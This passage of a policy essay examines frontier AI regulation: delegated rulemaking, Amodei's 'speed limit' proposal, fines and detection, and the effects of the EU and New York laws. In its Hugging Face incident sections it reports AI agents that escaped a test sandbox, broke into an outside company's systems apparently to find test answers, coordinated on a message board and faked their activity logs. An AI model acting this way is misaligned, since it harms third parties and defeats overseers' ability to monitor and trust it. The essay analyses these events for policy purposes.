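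Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's findings are compatible with this because they mostly concern tasks with checkable answers. The three researchers recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which helps with harms that a law arrives too late to prevent.

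### Making law faster

A legislature can save time by writing the goal into a statute and delegating the details to an agency. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, has proposed such a bill. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would define the industry's best safety practices for each category of risk, and a model that met them would be shielded from state-law liability for that risk. Liccardo expects the center to raise its standards as developers improve.

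Delegation only saves time if the agency acts, and the European Commission has been slow to use its power to update the AI Act's compute threshold. In the United States, companies can also challenge a new rule in court, and they have had better odds since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. Liccardo's bill has a further weakness, because the industry's best practice won't address a risk that every developer neglects.

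Governments can also issue interim rules, which take effect first and receive most of their scrutiny later. China published draft interim measures on generative AI in April 2023, and the measures took effect that August, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. China could move this quickly partly because no opposition party or independent court could delay the measures. The United States has also acted quickly in areas where its executive already has broad powers. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chips to China through an interim rule that took effect within days. Nvidia soon designed a chip for China that fell just below the limits, and officials took a year to tighten them. When officials skip consultation, they lose the chance to hear about such workarounds before a rule takes effect.

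*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, makes a more ambitious proposal that governments license private companies to regulate AI. The government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum risk of a certain harm, and each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government checked their results and revoked the licences of those that failed. A private regulator could rewrite its tests in a week, without waiting for a legislature, and could pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models.

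Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for the ratings of the mortgage securities they sold and could switch agencies. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by monitoring outcomes, which would work well for frequent harms such as fraud or biased hiring.

Judging private regulators by their safety records would work badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose developers under a good regulator have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and developers under a bad one have a 2% chance. After ten years, the good regulator has a 99% chance of a clean record, and the bad one has an 82% chance. The government would therefore need to inspect the regulators' methods, which would take much of the expertise it hoped to get from them.

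Frontier AI also has few developers, which makes regulation easier but leaves little business for competing regulators, and such organisations hardly exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a June 2026 OpenAI proposal that would depend on outside assessors. It found that the proposal described preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, far more fully than the assessors, measurements and thresholds the system would need. Building those would take years, so a regulatory market might delay the first rules but speed up later changes to them.

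### Making AI slower

The other way to close the gap is to slow AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were asking for the ability to slow down, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown.

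In September Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

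In November Amodei followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines federal legislation based on five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
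- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- **A speed limit.** After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The law would also govern the general rate of progress.

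Amodei thinks blocking models whose capabilities have outrun their safety and security is a more promising way to pace AI development than capping the computing power that companies use for research. He opposes a pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Critics accuse him of wanting rules that suit Anthropic.

Anthropic has adopted its own experimental waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) takes the difference as a sign of the pressure on developers to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Amodei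 called this "very substantial", given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a single company can't wait long without falling behind, and a law that bound all of its American rivals would make a longer wait much less risky.

Researchers have tried to estimate how much a waiting period would delay advanced AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the latest version of the group's model, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

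| Wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days, or 60 to 90 for Lifland | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

These delays may seem surprisingly short, since developers might train many new models on the way to superintelligence. Gould and Bostock explain that during each wait, research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In September Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, and a 60-day wait for each new model would provide about a third of one year in total. Olle Häggström, who wants AI developers to stop altogether, attacks the 14-day version in *Dario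 Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that dangerous self-improvement might take six more generations of models. Even if every wait added its full length, six would total 84 days.

Lifland's estimates also generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a developer might avoid the wait by releasing many modest upgrades to its own researchers. SB 27, a California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, deals with this by counting the wait from the developer's last change to the model's weights. During the wait, the developer could train the model, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research.

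SB 27 would also cap the share of computing power that the largest developers can use for frontier research. If Tadepalli is right about experiments, this cap may slow progress more than the wait does. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, think the bill could meaningfully slow AI development, though they have advised one of its co-sponsors. Both limits would begin on 1 April 2027, less than four months after the bill's introduction. Its supporters are therefore also counting on the legislature to work about three times as fast as it did on SB 53.

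### Using the time

If nobody does anything different during a delay, people face the same dangers a few months later. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense for a similar reason: the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks current models are capable enough for such research to be useful.

Bostrom's idea of differential technological development implies that a delay must also hold back dangerous capabilities more than the safeguards against them. Anthropic's pledge is at least designed to do this, because it covers only research aimed at improving capabilities, and staff may use a new model for safety work from the first day.

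Amodei says the six-week training delay helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, or how many the company would have fixed anyway. Lifland estimates, using a model, that the same delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. A delay can still be worthwhile when it barely affects the overall pace, because the next model would be harder to steal if Anthropic secured its systems before training it.

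A fixed wait ends on schedule even if the company has spent the time on marketing rather than safety work. Legislators could instead let the wait end only when embedded evaluators have finished testing the model, or when the company has fixed the problems they found. Amodei's proposal would allow this, since an agency could extend the wait. But the agency would then have to judge whether the model was safe enough, and Lifland expects such judgements to be contested because the science of assessing AI risk is still poor. A 60-day wait needs no such judgement, so it is much easier to write into law now.

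## Detecting and punishing violations

Even a rule as simple as a 60-day wait works only if someone notices when a company breaks it. The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what authorities can detect and correct. For frontier AI, this gap can easily be large because most of the evidence of a violation is on the developers' own computers.

To enforce a law, an authority must learn of a violation, prove it, impose a remedy and make sure the company obeys. The last step can take years. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, that barred it from misleading users about their privacy. The FTC later concluded that Facebook had broken the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty.

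Suppose an authority learns of 40% of violations, can prove half of those, and penalizes half of the ones it can prove. Any one violation then has a 10% chance of being punished (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5), even though the authority does a tolerable job at each step.

### When a fine is large enough

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating the decision to break a law as a calculation. On this view, a company that cares only about fines will comply if

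c < p · F,

where c is the cost of complying, p is the chance of punishment and F is the penalty.

New York's RAISE Act caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. For a company with revenue of $500 million, about the smallest the act covers, that is less than a day's sales. If the chance of punishment is 10%, the company has reason to spend up to $100,000 to comply, which probably wouldn't cover one experienced safety researcher's salary for a year. Even if punishment were certain, the company would spend no more than $1 million.

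The EU's maximum fine is €15 million for a company with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for a larger one. The last column of the table shows how likely punishment must be for a safeguard costing 10 million to be worth buying.

| Annual revenue | Law | Maximum fine | Worth spending if p is 10% | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 | None is high enough |
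| €500 million | EU AI Act | €15 million | €1.5 million | 67% |
| $20 billion | RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 | None is high enough |
| €20 billion | EU AI Act | €600 million | €60 million | 1.7% |

Authorities seldom impose the maximum, so these figures make both laws look stronger than they are. But a company may commit many violations, and the total depends on how a court counts them. Under the RAISE Act, twenty violations after the first, at up to $3 million each, could cost a company $60 million.

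Becker's condition suggests that a legislature can make up for weak detection by raising the fine, which costs the state almost nothing. But judges are reluctant to ruin a company over a paperwork offence. Criminologists also generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the severity of the punishment, though it is less clear whether companies do.

### What fines leave out

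A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, a quarter of it from the EU, would lose about €1.25 billion in sales if the European Commission took its models off the market for three months. That is about twice the maximum fine. The Commission would probably hesitate, because hospitals and businesses that relied on the models would lose them too. Courts can also order a company to stop a practice, with further penalties if it disobeys, and a lawsuit can make internal documents public.

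The cost of a damaged reputation is harder to estimate. Customers may leave after a scandal, and so may employees, who are scarce in this industry. Fear of losing them probably makes companies more careful than New York's fines alone would.

But the same fear gives a company a reason to hide an incident. Let R be the cost of the bad publicity and extra scrutiny that follow once an incident becomes known. Reporting the incident costs R for certain. Hiding it costs R plus the fine, but only if the authority finds out. The company will therefore report only if R < p(R + F), which is the same as

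F > R(1 − p)/p.

If R is $50 million and the authority has a 20% chance of discovering a hidden incident, the fine for hiding it has to exceed $200 million. A legislature that won't set fines that high can instead lower R by keeping reports confidential. Similarly, in American aviation, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. SB 53 also sends incident reports to the state rather than the public. This may make companies more willing to file them, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the state responds well.

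### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Amodei cited this incident when he called for slower development, and it is the best available example of how enforcement works under the new AI laws.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help and announced it on 16 July, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI then disclosed its role. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

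A victim with weaker security might have noticed nothing, so this case is a poor guide to how often such incidents come to light. OpenAI's openness is also hard to interpret, because Hugging Face had already published its own account. In the company's favour, it had disclosed a separate escape by another model one day earlier. But Reuters later tied OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website.

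SB 53's reporting duty played no part. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law firm O’Melveny lists the four kinds of critical safety incident in the law:

- someone obtains or alters a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result
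- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring

The developer lost control, but nobody died or was injured. The last kind seems closer to fitting, because outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. However, the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. Arguably, a hacking test isn't designed to elicit faked logs, but California's officials concluded that no report was due.

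So the first step failed in California because of the law's definitions, and better detection would not have helped. Legislators had expected incidents before release, since the statutory text published by Counsel Stack requires each report to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, but they set the required level of harm too high. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Later that month, OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

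### How American authorities responded

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older law to pursue OpenAI. He announced a formal investigation in August and served the company with a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

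*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state's complaint relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that long predates computers. The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

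The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $200,000, but courts can count many more violations than that. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million under the same law and a related one, after counting a very large number of misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants. An appeals court later reduced this to $302 million. Bonta is also asking for a court order against the defendant's practices, which could change its testing more than the money would.

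The suit is good evidence for Dickinson's view that general laws can cover new technology, since the Unfair Competition Law may apply where a statute written for frontier AI did not. It also shows the drawbacks of relying on general laws. The investigation began only after two companies had publicly disclosed what happened, the state sued about four months after the breach became public, and OpenAI may still win.

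Other American authorities mostly asked for information. Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI in August to preserve its records of the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a Senate subcommittee sent the company letters with questions. Mission Local says that members of Congress had demanded key records "to little avail".

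The FTC has stronger powers. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentioned reports at the start of October that the agency was about to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. Two weeks later, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

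The FTC has no federal frontier AI law to enforce, so it is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. A company that promises strong safeguards and doesn't have them may have deceived its customers. This makes voluntary promises partly enforceable, but it also rewards companies that promise very little.

### Europe's AI Office

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect about two weeks after the breach became public. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can fine a company simply for refusing to supply information. California's complaint about thin answers shows why that power is useful.

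Yet the EU had no better warning than California. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that providers of the riskiest models received extra questions. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. Lawyers dispute whether it does, Constantin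 reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Part of the difficulty is probably that the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has since asked the two companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how each company has changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are sensible, but in all of them the Commission is asking a company to describe its own conduct.

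Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same criticism in an open letter. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about things like compute use and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

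Verification requires people, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. As a rough guide to what they could achieve, METR's assessment of Anthropic took 27.5 person-weeks to study one question at one company. At that rate, 36 people working 44 weeks a year on nothing else could complete about 57 studies. That would cover about 14 models a year, with one study per model on each of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and manipulation.

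Fourteen is too few for the dozens of models above the Act's threshold, but may be enough for the most capable handful. Access is probably the bigger difficulty, since Anthropic invited METR in and other companies may resist. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission also faces criticism within Europe over its resources and the pace of enforcement.

Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside AI developers, an idea close to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Nuclear regulation provides a precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant, where they can watch daily work without waiting for the operator to report a problem.

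National governments are further behind. By March 2026, only eight of the EU's 27 members had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for supervising AI products, although the deadline was August 2025. The delay matters little for frontier models, which the AI Office supervises directly, but national authorities will do most of the supervising of banks, employers and hospitals that use AI. They have some time left, since the EU has postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

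### Disclosure, registration, licensing and audits

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether companies could comply with disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing requirements, and whether a government could administer them. It argues that legislators should settle both questions when they design a rule, because a duty that nobody can meet or check gives only the appearance of regulation. It also warns that rules can conflict. For example, testing a hiring tool for racial bias may require data on applicants' race that a privacy rule discourages employers from collecting.

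One of their examples is biological weapons. They argued that restricting language models might do little to prevent an attack, because Wikipedia offered similar pointers, and that controls on laboratories and suppliers of materials might work better. Models have improved so much since 2024 that the comparison with Wikipedia is out of date. But the point about enforcement still holds, because an inspector can check a supplier's shipments much more easily than a model's knowledge.

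A disclosure rule can demand information that nobody can collect, and an agency needs experts to judge what it receives. SB 53 leaves the methods to each developer, so companies' frameworks may be hard to compare. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) sees the same weakness in Europe. Each provider decides what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and none has to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices, so that every company would have to state what it chose but could choose freely. This would cost little and give an inspector something definite to check.

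An authority can use registration to identify whom to supervise. Guha and colleagues expect problems with the volume of registrations, evasion, and coordination between agencies, and they doubt that the criteria for registering would track risk. The first three problems are small for frontier developers because they are few and well known. The problem with the criteria is serious, for the same reasons that compute thresholds go out of date.

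Licensing helps enforcement because a company has to satisfy the authority before it acts, so the authority doesn't have to discover a violation first. Guha and colleagues object that it is hard to define one standard for a model that may both write advertisements and diagnose patients. An authority would also have to supervise the model after granting the licence, and the expense of licensing could protect established companies from competitors.

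In their assessment, audits appear to be the most effective of these tools, but they are expensive. Auditors lack agreed criteria and may depend financially on the companies they examine. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt the following year.

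The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face incident had a related problem. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published valuable findings. They reported, for example, that about 1,200 agents had found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and that 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited their inquiry to an 18-day period ending on 13 July, even though it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. An authority deciding whether OpenAI broke the law would need to know these things.

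### Improving the chance of detection

A compulsory audit can avoid some of these limits. The Illinois law's independence rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants the developer's business next year still has a reason to be lenient.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment with one group of factories, the economist Esther Duflo and several colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. The auditors became more honest, and the factories polluted less. Legislators could copy the random assignment and central payment for AI, though there are still few qualified auditors. Rechecking would be more difficult,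 because a model's danger is much harder to measure than a factory's emissions.

An authority can detect repeated misreporting without checking every result if it chooses its checks at random. Suppose the AI Office reran a random 20% of the evaluations that a developer reported, and a rerun always exposed a false result. A developer that misreported ten results would have an 89% chance of being caught at least once. Reruns can't expose dangerous behaviour that a model shows only when it doesn't recognise a test.

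*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recommends building this kind of capacity in California. It defends SB 53's approach of letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. But it says the state needs stronger independent assessment and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The attorney general's office has started building its own expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

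Employees can tell an authority about things that no test would find. Someone at OpenAI presumably saw the irregular activity in May. The AI Office now has a confidential channel for employees, a complaint form for the public, and another for companies that build on a provider's model. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but CalMatters (2025) notes that the protection applies to employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An ordinary engineer who notices a problem may therefore have less protection than a member of the safety team.

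Money might also encourage people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. At those rates, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 from a $1 million fine under the RAISE Act, which is little compensation for losing a career at a frontier developer. A €600 million fine in the EU would pay them at least €60 million.

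AI could also do much of the reading that supervision involves. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions during the attack. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 47 hours. An AI model could search them in minutes and pass the suspicious ones to an investigator. Similar tools could compare every version of a company's safety framework and flag weakened commitments. This would help an agency with 36 evaluators more than one with thousands.

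An agency that used AI to check a company's models would need to be careful about whose AI it used, because one built by the same company might share those models' faults. The agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified some of their own logs, so a law that relies on AI to supervise AI should also require developers to keep a copy of their models' logs that the models can't alter.

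## What AI laws have changed so far

Frontier AI laws are too new for there to be much evidence of their effects. The most closely studied AI law in the United States is a New York City rule about hiring software, and even there it is hard to tell how much has changed.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that scores or selects job applicants. Employers who use such software must tell applicants, pay for an independent audit every year and post a summary of the results online. The audit compares how often people of different races and sexes succeed. If 50 of 100 men advance and 42 of 100 women do, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.42/0.50, or 0.84. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Its supporters hoped that publicity would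 push employers toward fairer software.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audits and notices to applicants in the autumn of 2023, as if they were applying for jobs. They spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

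These numbers don't prove mass disobedience, even if they look like it. An employer needs an audit only if its software decides alone, counts for more than any other factor or overrules other evidence, and each employer judges for itself whether its software does. One company may need an audit while another using identical software doesn't. An employer that posted nothing might not use such software, might never have heard of the law, might be waiting for an auditor or might be hiding a bad result. If the law applied to 5% of the 267 employers, 14 audits would mean almost full compliance. If it applied to half of them, only about one in ten complied. Nobody knows the true share, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

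Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said Local Law 144 did not apply to them. One company said it used hiring software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, in order to comply. This is the clearest sign that the law changed how anyone hires. That change may not have made hiring fairer, since human recruiters also discriminate and nobody has to audit them.

The audits that employers did post look suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a related study said that many, if not most, tools on the market would fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Hiding a bad result can make financial sense, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published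 result could help someone win a much larger discrimination case.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 116 audits, in 44 reports, covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They also found that missing data could conceal bias. In the example above, suppose 20 more applicants did not state their sex, and all were women whom the software rejected. The success rate for women would then be 42 out of 120, or 35%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.7.

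In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection agency had found one problem in 32 posted audits, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. When they phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the agency.

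The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It also has a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement of all the laws the agency administers. Compliance may therefore improve. So far, Local Law 144 has produced a few dozen audits that employers would probably not have published otherwise, but nobody has shown that it has reduced discrimination against applicants.

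### Laws that follow industry practice

Compliance with frontier AI laws is easier to see, but many companies were already doing what the laws now require. CSIS found that the state bills that passed were mostly modest, and that some had been stronger at first. Legislators removed compulsory outside evaluations, whistleblower protection and a ban on releasing high-risk models from New York's RAISE Act. CSIS suggests that the mild final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved toward it. Illinois is the main exception, because it will require yearly audits from 2028.

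SB 53 accepts much of the paperwork that companies already produce. When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that a developer meets the law's reporting duties if its system cards already contain the required information. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies had also promised to publish safety frameworks, so most of the frameworks that SB 53 now requires would probably exist without it.

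This may underestimate the effect of legislation as a whole. CSIS thinks that laws and company practices developed together, because the same companies, researchers and campaign groups took part in the debates in Europe and the American states. A company that expects a legal duty in 2026 may adopt the practice voluntarily in 2024, partly in the hope of a milder law. A comparison of its conduct just before and just after the law took effect would then show no change, even though the prospect of the law had caused one earlier.

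The practices that these laws preserve were also fairly weak. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological terrorism or cyberterrorism. The index comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. In a separate rating by the nonprofit SaferAI, the best company scored 34% for the maturity of its risk management. A law that perfectly preserved the industry's practices at that point would still have left most companies without proper testing for the catastrophes that worried legislators.

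### What developers did under SB 53

On 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced its framework for complying with the law in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). The company had supported the law and had published a voluntary safety policy since 2023, so it would very likely have published something similar without the law.

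*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a new framework in May 2026. In it, the company promises to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's older voluntary framework has no assessment for loss of control, according to the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. Regulation therefore seems to have led OpenAI to add this serious danger to its list. California's SB 53 deserves only part of the credit, because it does not mention manipulation, while the EU's Code of Practice includes all four dangers.

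The new list has had little visible effect on how OpenAI assesses its models. The company released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and published no risk tiers for any of them. The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times this year. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies, and no court has ruled on the accusation. OpenAI did assess the models under its older framework, and rated Astra's hacking ability at the highest level of risk. But it had lost control of its own agents that summer, so the missing assessments concerned a danger it had good reason to take seriously.

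Outsiders found this possible violation by comparing two documents OpenAI had published. One advantage of a disclosure law is that it makes such checks possible. But ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, had warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expected enforcement to depend on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The allegations against OpenAI reached the public much as ARI expected, through a small nonprofit and a magazine.

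It is even harder to tell whether the law has made companies report incidents, because the reports are confidential. According to the security company ObjectSecurity, the state must begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries in 2027. Until then, the public can't know whether companies have filed many reports or none. Even a rising number of reports could mean either that AI had become more dangerous or that companies had become more honest.

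Older law has produced at least one change that is easier to trace. OpenAI needed the approval of the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure as a public benefit corporation in 2025. The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in return, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the company's plans. The campaign thinks the most important one is that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not its profits, when deciding on safety and security. OpenAI would have had little reason to accept that limit if it had not needed approval. Outsiders still can't see whether the directors make different decisions as a result.

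### The EU Code and delayed products

The EU's Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed all three. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

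According to CSIS, a company that signs the safety chapter must have outsiders evaluate a model unless it is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. The company must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. But a 2025 University of Oxford study cited by CSIS found that companies' safety frameworks already matched much of the chapter. Companies probably signed partly because the code demanded little that they had not already promised. The duty to use outside evaluators is more likely to have changed what companies do, since many state legislators tried and failed to impose it.

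Companies have also delayed products in Europe, which is at least a visible change. The best-documented delays came from older laws on privacy and competition:

| Product | What happened | Law involved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023 | Data protection |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, nearly four months after the US and Britain | Data protection |
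| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Reached the EU about five months after the US, in spring 2025 | Competition |
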